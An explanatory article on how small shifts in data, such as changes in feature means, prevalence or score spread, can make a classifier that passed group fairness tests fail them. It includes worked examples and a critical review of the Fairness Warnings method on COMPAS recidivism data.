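# How small shifts in feature means can make a fair classifier unfair

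## Group fairness measures and the ways data can change

Organisations use classifiers to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a university place. A classifier is a rule that turns a person's recorded features, such as age, income or years of experience, into a yes or no decision. Most classifiers first compute a score, a number that should rise with the chance of a good outcome, and return a yes when the score reaches a threshold. Researchers in algorithmic fairness test classifiers by comparing decisions across groups of people who share the same value of a protected attribute, such as sex, race or nationality. Each test uses one particular dataset, so the result can change when the same classifier is applied to people who differ from those in the test.

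Suppose a hiring tool relies heavily on years of experience. In the year of its fairness check, 500 women and 500 men apply, and the tool picks 165 women and 200 men for interview. The selection rate, the share of a group that the tool picks, is 33% for women and 40% for men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.825, which is above the employer's pass mark of 0.8, so the tool passes. A year later, another 500 women and 500 men apply. The men closely resemble the previous year's men, and the tool again picks 200 of them. The women average 5.4 years of experience, down from 5.6, and the tool picks 155 of them, ten fewer than before. The ratio drops to 0.775, so the tool fails.

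The example is artificial, but Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019) observed in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML* that minor demographic differences in data can broadly affect the group fairness of models trained to be fair. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* that a model that treats groups alike in one hospital may fail to do so in a hospital that serves another community. They add that most evaluations don't test for this problem, because the training and test data come from the same population. Researchers use "source data" for the data on which a classifier was trained and checked, and "target data" for the data on which it is then used.

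### Four measures from one table of counts

The employer's check used only the decisions. Other measures also need the true outcome, which here is whether an applicant would do well in the job. Suppose the employer somehow knew this outcome for every applicant in the first year.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well, selected | 125 | 160 |
| Would do well, rejected | 75 | 90 |
| Would not do well, selected | 40 | 40 |
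| Would not do well, rejected | 260 | 210 |
| All applicants | 500 | 500 |

Write D = 1 for a yes, Y = 1 for a positive true outcome and G for the group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates:

|P(D = 1 | G = women) − P(D = 1 | G = men)| = |165/500 − 200/500| = 0.07

The disparate impact ratio compares the same two rates by division:

lower selection rate / higher selection rate = 0.33 / 0.40 = 0.825

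Papers differ on which group's selection rate goes in the numerator. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) always divides the minority group's rate by the majority's. With women as the minority, this does not change the table above. But if the tool selected 55% of women and 40% of men, the paper's ratio would be 1.375, which passes, while dividing the lower rate by the higher would give 0.73, which fails.

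Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced two measures that bring in the true outcome. The equal opportunity gap looks only at people whose true outcome is positive. It is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, the share of such people whom the classifier selects:

|P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = women) − P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = men)| = |125/200 − 160/250| = 0.015

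Equalized odds is stricter. It asks for equal true positive rates and also for equal false positive rates, the share selected among people whose true outcome is negative:

|P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = women) − P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = men)| = |40/300 − 40/250| = 0.027

So the same tool has a gap of seven points on one measure and 1.5 points on another. Most of the difference comes from prevalence, the share of a group that is actually positive, which is 40% among the women and 50% among the men.

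Hardt and colleagues raised two objections to demographic parity. An employer can satisfy it by choosing good candidates from one group and unsuitable ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever prevalence differs between the groups. A perfect classifier would select 40% of these women and 50% of these men, so its demographic parity gap would be ten points, wider than the actual tool's, even though its equal opportunity gap would be zero.

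Barrainkua and colleagues note that equal opportunity assumes the recorded outcomes are free from bias. If managers underrate women, the record of who "did well" already contains that prejudice. Equal opportunity is also harder to check in practice, because selection rates are available on the day of the decision, while true outcomes arrive months or years later and usually never arrive for rejected applicants.

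### Fair within a tolerance

No real classifier produces exactly equal rates, so in practice "fair" means "within a tolerance". Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, call a classifier ε-fair on a given data distribution when its disparity there is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

The best-known choice is the four-fifths rule, or 80% rule. Under 1978 US guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (a ratio under 0.8) as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) is now close to withdrawing these guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

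The guidelines allow exceptions on both sides of this threshold. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. The second exception matters in an example from *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), where an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women, for a ratio of 0.75. Selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.

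The result also depends on whether the test uses the ratio of selection rates or the difference between them. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) defines both tests with a tolerance ε, so that the ratio must be at least 1 − ε and the difference at most ε. With ε at 0.2, the hiring tool's second year fails the ratio test (0.775) but easily passes the difference test (0.09). The two tests diverge further when selection rates are low. For example, rates of 1% and 2% have a ratio of 0.5 but differ by only one percentage point.

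*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) shows in general terms that the result of the test can also depend on which decision is counted. In the second year the tool rejects 60% of men and 69% of women. The ratio of those rates is 0.87, which is above the 0.8 threshold, although the same decisions failed the test when the employer counted interviews.

A fairness flip occurs when a measure crosses such a line because the data changed while the classifier did not. The change in the measure can be small. The hiring tool flipped when its ratio fell by 0.05, because the ratio started only 0.025 above the line. Another tool's ratio could fall from 0.98 to 0.82, more than three times as far, and still pass. A report that a classifier "became unfair" is therefore hard to interpret without the values before and after, and some idea of how much they vary by chance.

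Passing or failing these measures also doesn't establish whether the decisions are just. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, decision and, where the measure uses it, true outcome. Suppose one employer's tool scores applicants higher for a skill the job needs, while another's scores them lower for career breaks taken for childcare. Both could produce exactly the table above. Most people would judge the two employers differently, even though all four measures would be the same. Chen and colleagues likewise limit their notion of fairness to statistical discrepancies between groups. Watkins and colleagues similarly note that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact.

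### What can change in the data

A mean shift is a change in the average of a feature between source and target data, overall or within a group. One example is the drop in women's average experience from 5.6 to 5.4 years. Averages get attention partly because they are easy to obtain. Slack and colleagues observe that police forces publish general crime statistics, so someone in a precinct could compare averages without access to individual records. But comparing averages doesn't show why the data changed, and researchers have separate names for the processes that cause such changes.

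Covariate shift means that the distribution of the features changes while the chance of a positive outcome given the features stays fixed. An example is a recession in which many loan applicants have lower incomes than before, but applicants with a given income are still as likely to repay. Both kinds of gap can change because the mix of people within each group is different, including among those who would repay. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses a looser definition that counts any change in the distribution of features as covariate shift, which would include every mean shift. The stricter definition, which Barrainkua and colleagues use, is more informative because it also specifies what has stayed the same.

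Prevalence shift, or label shift, works from the other end. The share of true positives in a group changes, while positives and negatives each keep their usual features. A disease becomes more common in one region, say, and the patients who have it show the same symptoms as before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, worked out what this does to a fixed classifier, starting from an identity that holds in any group:

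selection rate = prevalence × true positive rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

For the women in the table that is 0.40 × 0.625 + 0.60 × 0.133 = 0.33. Under a pure prevalence shift the two error rates on the right stay the same, because they depend only on how the classifier scores positives and negatives. A tool that satisfied equal opportunity or equalized odds on the source data therefore still does on the target data, but its selection rate changes. If prevalence among women falls to 36%, the formula gives 0.31, or about 155 women out of 500, and the hiring tool fails the four-fifths test even though its equal opportunity gap is still 0.015.

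Asiaee and Aryan prove that a classifier better than chance in both groups cannot achieve exact demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences, unless the prevalences in the two groups change in one particular proportion. The restriction is much weaker if parity only has to hold within a tolerance. In this example, prevalence among women could fall from 40% to about 38% before the ratio crossed 0.8.

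Demographic shift is a change in the proportions of the groups, as when a mostly male profession starts to attract more women. If the new applicants in each group resemble the earlier ones, each group keeps its selection rate and true positive rate, so the shift does not affect these fairness measures. A shift in some other attribute can affect them. For example, an influx of young applicants can change the age mix among women more than among men, and the gap in these rates between the sexes may well change.

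In concept shift, the link between features and outcome changes. For example, people's tastes drift with age or fashion, so the same viewing history no longer predicts what someone will enjoy. Using a classifier can also cause concept shift, according to *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022). If a school flags pupils at risk of dropping out and then tutors them, pupils with the same records as last year's may drop out less often. When the distribution of features stays the same in every group but their link to the outcome changes, selection rates cannot change because the classifier receives the same inputs, but true positive rates can. This is the reverse of prevalence shift, and a monitor that tracked only demographic parity would miss the change.

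### One average, several causes

Any of these changes can shift a feature's mean. Suppose women who would do well in the job average eight years of experience and the other women average four. At a prevalence of 40%, the women's overall average is 5.6 years, and at 36% it is 5.44. The four-point fall in prevalence, with no other change, therefore accounts for both the lower average and the ten lost interviews. A covariate shift could produce the same two numbers if a local college started sending recent graduates, but then the equal opportunity gap might move as well.

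A demographic shift changes the average across all applicants without changing the average within either group. If men average 7 years and women 5.6, raising the women's share from half to three-fifths lowers the overall average from 6.3 to about 6.2. In concept shift, narrowly defined, the distribution of the features stays the same, so their means do too. Barrainkua and colleagues note that researchers also use the term more broadly, for changes in other conditional distributions, and those can change a feature's mean. For example, grade inflation raises average marks while the share of able students stays the same, so a given mark indicates less ability than it did before.

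Barrainkua and colleagues say that most real shifts are mixtures of types, so the pure types are more useful for reasoning about shifts than for diagnosing them. Telling the types apart requires target outcomes, which tend to be missing. Asiaee and Aryan show how to estimate the new prevalences and fairness gaps from target data without outcomes, but their method assumes that the shift is a prevalence shift.

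An average also doesn't show where in the distribution a change took place. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their own work on mean shifts has this limit, since more complex changes can affect both the mean and fairness in ways that the mean does not capture. Suppose eight women with 15 years of experience replace eight with 25. The average for 500 women falls from 5.6 to 5.44 years, exactly as before, but if 15 years is more than enough to clear the threshold, no decision changes and the ratio stays at 0.825. Suppose instead that ten women who were just above the threshold each have three months less experience and land just below it. The average falls by only about two days, but the tool now fails the fairness test.

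## A worked example with one score, one threshold and two groups

Anyone who knows the full distribution of scores in each group can calculate how far an average must move before a fairness test fails. The calculation is easiest with bell-shaped scores. Suppose a classifier gives each person a score and returns a yes at 1 or above. In each of two groups the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Group A has a mean of 0.30 and group B a mean of 0.15. The selection rate of a group with mean μ is the area under its curve to the right of the threshold t:

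selection rate = 1 − Φ(t − μ)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The selection rate is 1 − Φ(0.70) = 24.2% for group A and 1 − Φ(0.85) = 19.8% for group B. The gap is 4.4 points and the disparate impact ratio is 0.82, so the classifier passes the four-fifths test.

### Lowering one group's scores

If every score in group B falls by 0.05, with no change to group A or to the classifier, group B's selection rate drops to 18.4% and the ratio to 0.76. A fall of 0.10 takes the ratio to 0.71. A fall of about 0.015 is enough to bring the ratio down to 0.8. On a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, that is a drop of 1.5 points in group B's average.

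The reason such small shifts matter is easiest to see by asking who loses a yes. When every score falls by a small amount δ, the people affected are those who were above the threshold by less than δ. On a graph of the scores they occupy a strip of width δ, and the height of the strip is the density of scores at the threshold. So:

change in selection rate ≈ density at the threshold × mean shift

For normal scores, the density at the threshold is φ(t − μ), where φ is the standard normal curve. This is also the derivative of the selection rate with respect to μ. For group B it is φ(0.85) = 0.278, so a fall of 0.05 in the mean should lower the selection rate by 1.39 percentage points. The exact drop is 1.36 points, slightly less than the estimate, because each successive strip holds slightly fewer people. The strip argument works for any smooth distribution, as long as the whole distribution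 shifts by the same amount.

Dividing the density by the selection rate gives the proportional effect on the ratio of a small shift in the mean. For group B that is 0.278 / 0.198 = 1.41, so each 0.01 off the mean lowers the ratio by about 1.4%. This effect grows as the decision gets more selective. With a threshold of 2, group B's selection rate is only 3.2%. A fall of 0.10 in its mean lowers that rate by just 0.7 points, but this is a fifth of the rate, so the ratio also falls by a fifth. A small shift in the mean can therefore easily make a very selective process fail a test based on the ratio, but is much less likely to make it fail one based on the difference.

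Personnel psychologists have used this arithmetic for years to predict whether a hiring test will satisfy the four-fifths rule. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens (2009), in *Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off*, tabulate the ratio of the groups' selection rates for normal scores against d, the difference between the two groups' means in standard deviations. When a quarter of the majority group is selected, the ratio is 0.88 at d = 0.1 and 0.77 at d = 0.2. The example here, with d = 0.15, falls between the two. At d = 0.2, the ratio is 0.84 if half the majority group is selected and 0.69 if a tenth is.

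These are expected values, and results in real applicant pools can differ noticeably from them. Sackett and colleagues consider a pool of 300 applicants, 60 of them from the minority, competing for 30 jobs. Even if the two groups' scores had identical distributions, the ratio would be below 0.8 about 24% of the time.

### Lowering both groups' scores

Suppose instead that a recession takes 0.30 off everyone's score. The groups' means are still 0.15 apart, but both selection rates fall.

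| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 24.2% | 19.8% | 4.4 | 0.82 |
| Group B down 0.05 | 24.2% | 18.4% | 5.8 | 0.76 |
| Group B down 0.10 | 24.2% | 17.1% | 7.1 | 0.71 |
| Both groups down 0.30 | 15.9% | 12.5% | 3.4 | 0.79 |

In the last row the gap has narrowed by a full point while the ratio has dropped below 0.8. Both numbers measure demographic parity, but the classifier became fairer by the first and less fair by the second. Group A has more people near the threshold (a density of 0.312 against 0.278), so its selection rate falls by more points. But group B's selection rate was lower to begin with, so it falls by a larger proportion. With normal scores and equal spreads, the ratio always gets worse for the lower-scoring group when everyone's score falls by the same amount. The gap can widen or narrow, because it peaks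 at 6.0 points when the threshold is midway between the two means and shrinks as the threshold moves away in either direction.

James Scanlan, a lawyer in Washington, has made a long campaign out of this pattern. In the example that Scanlan (2021), in *A Criminal Justice Reform Premise That Is Statistically Flawed*, works through, 80% of one group and 63% of another pass a test, a ratio of 1.27. Lowering the cutoff until 95% of the first group pass lets about 87% of the second through, and the ratio falls to 1.09. Meanwhile the ratio of failure rates climbs from 1.85 to 2.6. (Lowering a cutoff has the same effect as raising everyone's score.)

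Real scores behave similarly. Scanlan cites figures from the news organisation ProPublica on a score that predicts reoffending. If courts released only defendants in the lowest-risk tenth of the scale, white defendants would be released 2.53 times as often as Black defendants. If courts released everyone outside the highest-risk tenth, white defendants would be released 1.05 times as often, but Black defendants would be refused release 2.88 times as often as white defendants, up from 1.25 times under the stricter rule. Scanlan concludes that all these ratios are unsound measures and that people mistake changes in them for changes in bias. The warning about misreading seems right, but the arithmetic doesn't show that the ratios are unsound. A ratio of 0.79 is still a correct statement of group B's chances relative to group A's.

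The two measures can disagree much more than they do in the table. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and counted adverse answers such as "sick" or "suspect". On healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points and a ratio of nine. Llama-3.2-Vision had a gap of 11.8 points between men and women on the same questions, but a ratio of only 1.3. However, the ratio of nine depends on very few answers. With 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions, 0.1% is about one adverse answer.

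Researchers have not settled on which version to prefer. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) notes that both are in use and cites Indrė Žliobaitė's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret. Khazaie and colleagues report both. *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification* (2015) gives a third option, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same overall acceptance rate. If groups A and B are equally large, that rate starts at 22.0%, and the largest possible gap is 44 points, which would occur if every yes went to one group. After the recession, the largest possible gap is 28 points. The normalised gap rises from 10% to 12%, in agreement with the ratio. They agree because, with equal groups and fewer than half of people selected, the normalised gap is (1 − ratio) / (1 + ratio), so it contains the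 same information.

### From feature averages to the score

People who monitor a classifier often have averages for its features and none for its score. If the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the features, one set of averages converts into the other exactly:

change in mean score = w₁ × change in mean of feature 1 + w₂ × change in mean of feature 2 + …

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses the same sum to split the score gap between two groups into contributions from individual features. The raw size of a feature's shift is a poor guide to its effect on decisions, because a feature with a weight near zero can shift a lot without changing any decision, while even a slight shift in a heavily weighted feature can affect decisions.

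Small shifts also add up. Suppose the score adds 0.10 for each year of experience, 0.02 for each mark on a test and 0.20 for a personal referral. In group B, average experience falls by a tenth of a year, the average mark by half a point, and the share of applicants with a referral by five percentage points. Each change takes 0.01 off the mean score. Any one change alone would leave the ratio at about 0.805, which still passes, but any two together give 0.794, and all three give 0.78. Someone who checked each feature separately might reasonably dismiss all three changes. Shifts can also cancel out. If average experience had fallen by two-tenths of a year while the average mark rose by one point, the mean score would not have moved.

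Sackett and colleagues give a related formula for combining several tests with equal weight. If each of k tests is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and the average correlation between them is r, the difference between the groups on the combined score is:

d = (sum of the tests' own d values) / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

Suppose four uncorrelated tests each have d = 0.1. Each test passes when used alone at a 25% selection rate, with a ratio of 0.88. The combined score has d = 0.4 / √4 = 0.2, and its ratio is 0.77. The differences in means add up across the tests, but the spread grows more slowly because each person's high and low marks partly cancel. If the four tests were perfectly correlated, d would stay at 0.1.

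Calculating the selection rate from the mean score also requires assuming that the distribution keeps its shape as it moves. Models such as decision trees don't have fixed weights. A tree that splits only on whether someone has at least five years of experience is unaffected by any change that leaves everybody on the same side of five.

### Equal mean shifts with unequal effects

The assumption about shape fails when the mean moves because the share of positives has changed. In one example group, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for actual positives and −1 for actual negatives, both with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is 0 and 40% of the group are positive. The true positive rate is then 84.1%, the false positive rate 15.9%, the selection rate 43.2% and the mean score −0.2.

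There are many ways to raise that mean to zero. Prevalence could rise to 50%, everyone's score could rise by 0.2, only the positives' scores could rise, by 0.5 each, or only the negatives' scores could rise, by a third of a point each. Suppose a second group starts out identical to the first, so that both fairness gaps begin at zero, and never changes.

| What raises the mean by 0.2 | Selection rate | True positive rate | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
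|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises to 50% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 6.8 | 0 |
| Everyone up 0.2 | 48.1% | 88.5% | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Positives up 0.5 | 46.8% | 93.3% | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Negatives up 0.33 | 48.8% | 84.1% | 5.6 | 0 |

With a tolerance of five points, the first change breaks only demographic parity, the third breaks only equal opportunity, and the second breaks neither. The fourth breaks demographic parity, and it also breaks equalized odds because the false positive rate rises to 25.2%. So a change in the mean does not determine the change in fairness. The same movement in the mean changes the selection rate by 3.7 to 6.8 points here, so Barach goes too far in describing the gap in scores and the gap in selection rates as "two views of the same quantity".

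The strip argument helps to explain the spread of results. When everyone's score rises by 0.2, only people who were less than 0.2 below the threshold change from a no to a yes. The density at the threshold is 0.242, so the shift raises the share who get a yes by about 4.8 percentage points. A rise in prevalence from 40% to 50% has the same effect on the scores as moving a tenth of the group from the negatives' curve to the positives' and leaving everyone else alone. The move adds 2 to each of their scores, and about two-thirds of that tenth cross the threshold.

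### Why equal opportunity survives a prevalence shift

The zero in the first row of the table is exact, and the proof is short. The true positive rate in group g is:

P(score ≥ t | Y = 1, G = g)

By definition, a prevalence shift doesn't change the distribution of features among positives. Because the classifier is fixed, the distribution of their scores doesn't change either, so the share of positives above the threshold, which is the true positive rate, stays the same. The same reasoning applies to negatives and the false positive rate. The equal opportunity gap is also unchanged, because it is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates.

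Selection rates do depend on prevalence. With π for prevalence, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate, the earlier identity for the selection rate rearranges to:

selection rate = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

This is a straight line in π with slope TPR − FPR. In the example the slope is 0.841 − 0.159 = 0.683, so ten points of prevalence add 6.8 points. A classifier that guessed at random would have a slope of zero, and a perfect one would have a slope of one. Better classifiers therefore pass more of any change in prevalence on to their selection rates, which is why Chen and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy and the transfer of demographic parity. With two groups, the signed difference between their selection rates changes by:

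(TPR_A − FPR_A) × change in π_A − (TPR_B − FPR_B) × change in π_B

Demographic parity can still hold, because the two terms can cancel. They did not cancel in simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, where the demographic parity gap grew from near zero to more than 20 points while the equalized odds gap stayed around three points.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, extend the argument to a model's internal representation, the intermediate numbers from which it computes a score. If positives look alike across groups in that representation, and negatives do too, they will still look alike after a prevalence shift. If the groups look alike only as a whole, the shift can make them differ. One of their examples of such a shift is less convincing. They suggest that prevalence could rise because doctors update diagnostic criteria to fit one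 group better, but new criteria would probably bring in patients unlike those diagnosed before, which would also change the features of positives.

### When the true positive rate moves too

That objection matters because the result depends on positives keeping the same features. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, offer a rule of thumb based on whether the outcome causes the features or the features cause the outcome. If the outcome causes the features, prevalence can change by itself. Their example is a factory where an under-heated element leaves an uneven coating on fluorescent tubes. As the elements age, more tubes come out faulty, but a faulty tube gives the same test readings as before. If the features cause the outcome, more positives usually means that the features have changed, so error rates are unlikely to stay fixed.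 Lending looks closer to this second kind, since income and debts affect whether people repay. So does hiring, to the extent that experience makes people better at the job.

Even where the outcome produces the features, Fawcett and Flach note that a classifier's true positive rate can change if positives come in several types and the mix of types changes. Their example is mobile phone fraud, where different kinds of fraudster behave differently. Suppose a detector catches 95% of one kind and 51% of another. With 30 fraudsters of the first kind and 10 of the second, its true positive rate is 84%. If ten more of the second kind appear, the rate falls to 77%, although neither kind has changed its behaviour.

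Medicine has the best evidence on how often this happens. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined by a trait, such as blood glucose, exceeding a fixed level, and a test that measures the trait with some error. Lowering the population's average for the trait made the disease rarer and also lowered the true positive rate, because more of the remaining patients were only just above that level and easy to miss. They also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which found a significant association between prevalence and the tests' error rates. This suggests that an auditor should check the assumption before relying on it.

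The second row of the earlier table has a similar ambiguity. In that row, everyone's score rises by 0.2 while true outcomes stay the same, as with grade inflation, and the true positive rate rises to 88.5%. If the scores rise by the same amount but people with any given score are still as likely to be positive as before (a covariate shift), prevalence rises to 44.4% and the true positive rate only to 85.7%. The equal opportunity gap is 4.4 points in the first case and 1.6 in the second. The distribution of scores and the selection rate (48.1%) are the same in both, so telling the two cases apart requires data on outcomes.

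Fairness can also change when the group means stay the same. *Local Law 144* (2023), a study of metrics for New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, compares two groups whose scores both average 50 but have standard deviations of 6 and 14. A threshold of 50 selects half of each group. A threshold of 60 selects 4.8% of the first and 23.8% of the second, a ratio of 0.20. A metric that compares mean scores shows no difference between the groups at either threshold. A change in spread over time can also make selection rates less equal. In the earlier example with groups A and B, suppose group B's mean stays at 0.15 but its standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Its selection rate falls to 17.2%, almost the same drop as when its mean fell by 0.10, and the ratio is again 0.71.

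## Recidivism data and the search for mean shifts that break a fair model

The calculations so far required the distribution of scores in each group. A court considering a risk assessment tool from another county often has only averages, such as the mean age of local defendants. In January 2020, Slack and colleagues presented Fairness Warnings, a method meant to tell such a court which differences in averages should deter it from using the tool. They altered the averages in a set of test data 2,000 times, recorded when a classifier trained to be fair stopped passing the fairness test, and summarized the failures in a scoring rule short enough to apply by hand.

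### From a fair classifier to a points rule

The main experiment used the COMPAS data set, a collection of records on defendants in Broward County, Florida, that journalists compiled and described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS is a commercial score from 1 to 10 that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Slack and colleagues used the records but not the score, and trained their own neural networks to predict whether police would arrest a defendant again within two years. They treated a low-risk label as the positive outcome and compared Black defendants with everyone else.

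Ordinary training penalises a network for wrong predictions. To improve demographic parity, one network's training added a penalty equal to one minus the share of Black defendants who get the low-risk label. For another network, aimed at equal opportunity, the penalty counted only Black defendants with no new arrest. Neither penalty depends on the other group's rates, so both promote equality only indirectly. On the fifth of the data kept for testing, the demographic parity network was 58% accurate and had a disparate impact ratio of 0.81, with Black defendants' rate in the numerator, against a pass mark of 0.8. The equal opportunity network was 54% accurate, and its ratio of true positive rates was 0.68, against a pass mark of 0.6.

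The researchers then made 2,000 altered copies of the test data. For a numerical feature such as age, they drew one random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and the feature's standard deviation, and added it to everyone's value. For a yes/no feature, they drew a new share of yeses and reassigned the values at random to match it. They ran each network, unchanged, on every copy and recorded whether it passed. The demographic parity network failed on 800 copies and the equal opportunity network on 550.

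In the last step, the researchers used SLIM to predict the failures from the shifts. SLIM builds a whole-number points system and drops any feature that adds little accuracy. It kept two of the eight features.

| | Demographic parity rule | Equal opportunity rule |
|---|---|---|
| Points per prior charge above the original mean of 3.2 | 20 | 24 |
| Points per year of age above the original mean of 34.5 | −2 | −2 |
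| Predicts a failure if the total is below | −1 | −19 |
| Accuracy on copies kept for testing | 88% | 86% |

To use the demographic parity rule, a court would subtract 3.2 from its defendants' average number of prior charges and multiply by 20, then subtract 34.5 from their average age and multiply by −2. If the two results add up to less than −1, the rule predicts that the network will fail the four-fifths test. For example, if defendants are three years older on average but have the same number of prior charges, the total is −6, which triggers a warning. The equal opportunity rule also gives −6 but doesn't trigger a warning, because its limit is −19. One fewer prior charge on average would trigger one, at −24.

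Slack and colleagues advise people to use the warnings only to rule out a classifier, because a network that triggers no warning may still be unsafe to use.

The accuracy figures are a little less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Always predicting a pass would have been right 60% of the time for demographic parity and 72.5% for equal opportunity. A random forest of 200 decision trees, too many to apply by hand, reached 94% and 89%.

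Taken literally, the demographic parity rule gives a warning when average age rises by more than six months, or when average prior charges fall by more than 0.05. The equal opportunity rule requires a rise of 9.5 years in average age or a fall of about 0.8 in average prior charges. Much of this difference is probably because the demographic parity network began only 0.01 above its pass mark, while the equal opportunity network began 0.08 above its own. With a pass mark of 0.8, the equal opportunity network would have failed before any shift.

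### How fair and accurate the networks were

ProPublica's published counts for COMPAS allow a rough comparison. COMPAS's low-risk label matched the outcome for 65% of 7,214 defendants. Among those with no new arrest, 55% of Black defendants and 78% of the others got that label, a ratio of 0.71. So the equal opportunity network was about 11 points less accurate than COMPAS and, on these figures, no more equal. The demographic parity network improved on COMPAS's disparate impact ratio of 0.61 but was about seven points less accurate.

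An even simpler rule, labelling every defendant low risk, would have been as accurate as the equal opportunity network, because 54.5% of defendants in ProPublica's main sample had no new arrest. Its rates would also have been perfectly equal across groups, and no mean shift could have changed that. These 2020 results illustrate a method, but they are weak evidence about how often a useful fair classifier fails.

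### Communities and Fair-MAML

Slack and colleagues also proposed Fair-MAML, a way to build a new classifier when no existing one is suitable. It adds their fairness penalty to every task in MAML, a method that trains a network on many related tasks so that it can be adapted with one more training step on a few new records. They tested it on the Communities and Crime data, in which each record is a US community, each state is a task, and the network predicts whether a community is in the upper half of its state for violent crime. After training on 25 states, they adapted the network to five others using ten communities from each. Fair-MAML offered a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than an ordinary network adapted in the same way. It also beat LAFTR, a rival method, even when LAFTR had 30 communities, but with 50 the two performed about equally well. Fair-MAML needs many related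 tasks to learn from, and they acknowledge that in practice there may be only a few.

Slack and colleagues then applied Fairness Warnings to Fair-MAML networks in one randomly chosen state. The demographic parity network failed on 966 of 2,000 altered copies and the equal opportunity network on 752. The scoring rules were right 71% and 68% of the time, against 52% and 62% for always predicting a pass. Some of the increases that trigger a warning are not small, although Slack and colleagues say that seemingly small differences between states, such as a couple of dozen extra police officers, could cause unfairness. The average community had only 77 officers, and the rule gives a warning on that basis alone only if the number rises by more than 28, which is over a third. The equal opportunity rule gives a warning when the average police budget also rises by over a third, from $3 million to more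 than $4 million.

### How realistic the altered copies were

Small shifts are rare in the COMPAS experiment too. Assuming standard deviations of 12 years for age and five for prior charges, everyone would be at least 12 years older or younger in about a third of the copies. Only about ten of the 2,000 copies would have an average age within a year of the original and average prior charges within half a charge.

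The yes/no features changed even more. The new share of yeses was drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and draws below 0 or above 1 were set to 0 or 1. As a result, for any one feature, everyone has the same value in more than three-fifths of the copies. A copy might contain only men. The six-month limit on age therefore comes from a straight line that SLIM fitted almost entirely to large shifts, and the 88% accuracy was also measured on large shifts.

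Adding a constant to everyone's value also creates records that no real person could have. Subtracting one prior charge from every record leaves first-time defendants with minus one, and subtracting 12 years from every age turns 20-year-olds into eight-year-olds. Each feature shifts independently, so a shifted copy of the data can make defendants much older and their records far shorter, although people can only accumulate charges as they age. A network's predictions for such records depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Reweighting real records until a feature reaches a chosen mean would avoid this problem, because every record would still describe a real person.

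The copies also leave out shifts that affect one group more than another. Adding the same number to everyone's age preserves the difference between the groups' average ages. Reassigning a yes/no feature at random removes any difference between the groups in that feature, apart from chance. No copy represents a county where the average age fell among Black defendants but not among other defendants, the kind of change that moved the ratio most easily in the worked example.

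The direction of the rules is hard to explain. ProPublica found that younger defendants and those with more prior charges tended to get higher COMPAS scores. If the networks treated these features similarly, an older population with fewer charges would get more low-risk labels in both groups. If the scores were bell-shaped, that would push the ratio towards 1, but according to the rules, the networks fail on such a population. Slack and colleagues do not discuss this. The fairness penalty may have led the networks to use the features in an unusual way, or the networks may give erratic predictions for records unlike any in their training data.

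### Equal opportunity with the old outcomes

Equal opportunity depends on outcomes as well as decisions, and Slack and colleagues describe no step that updates the outcomes. If a copy gives everyone an extra prior charge, the people with no new arrest still have no new arrest. This is reasonable when only the recording has changed. Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, raise a realistic case when they ask whether a tool should count past convictions for acts that are no longer crimes. A county that stopped counting them would lower its average without any change in behaviour. (Even then, the reduction would differ from person to person.)

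The old outcomes fit less well when defendants in a new county really have longer records, because more of them would probably be arrested again. Simulating a covariate shift would require drawing new outcomes to match the new features. In the earlier example with normal scores, keeping the old outcomes made the equal opportunity gap almost three times as wide. So the 550 equal opportunity failures are some evidence about the effects of changes in record-keeping, but much weaker evidence about moving a tool to a different population, which was the use Slack and colleagues had in mind.

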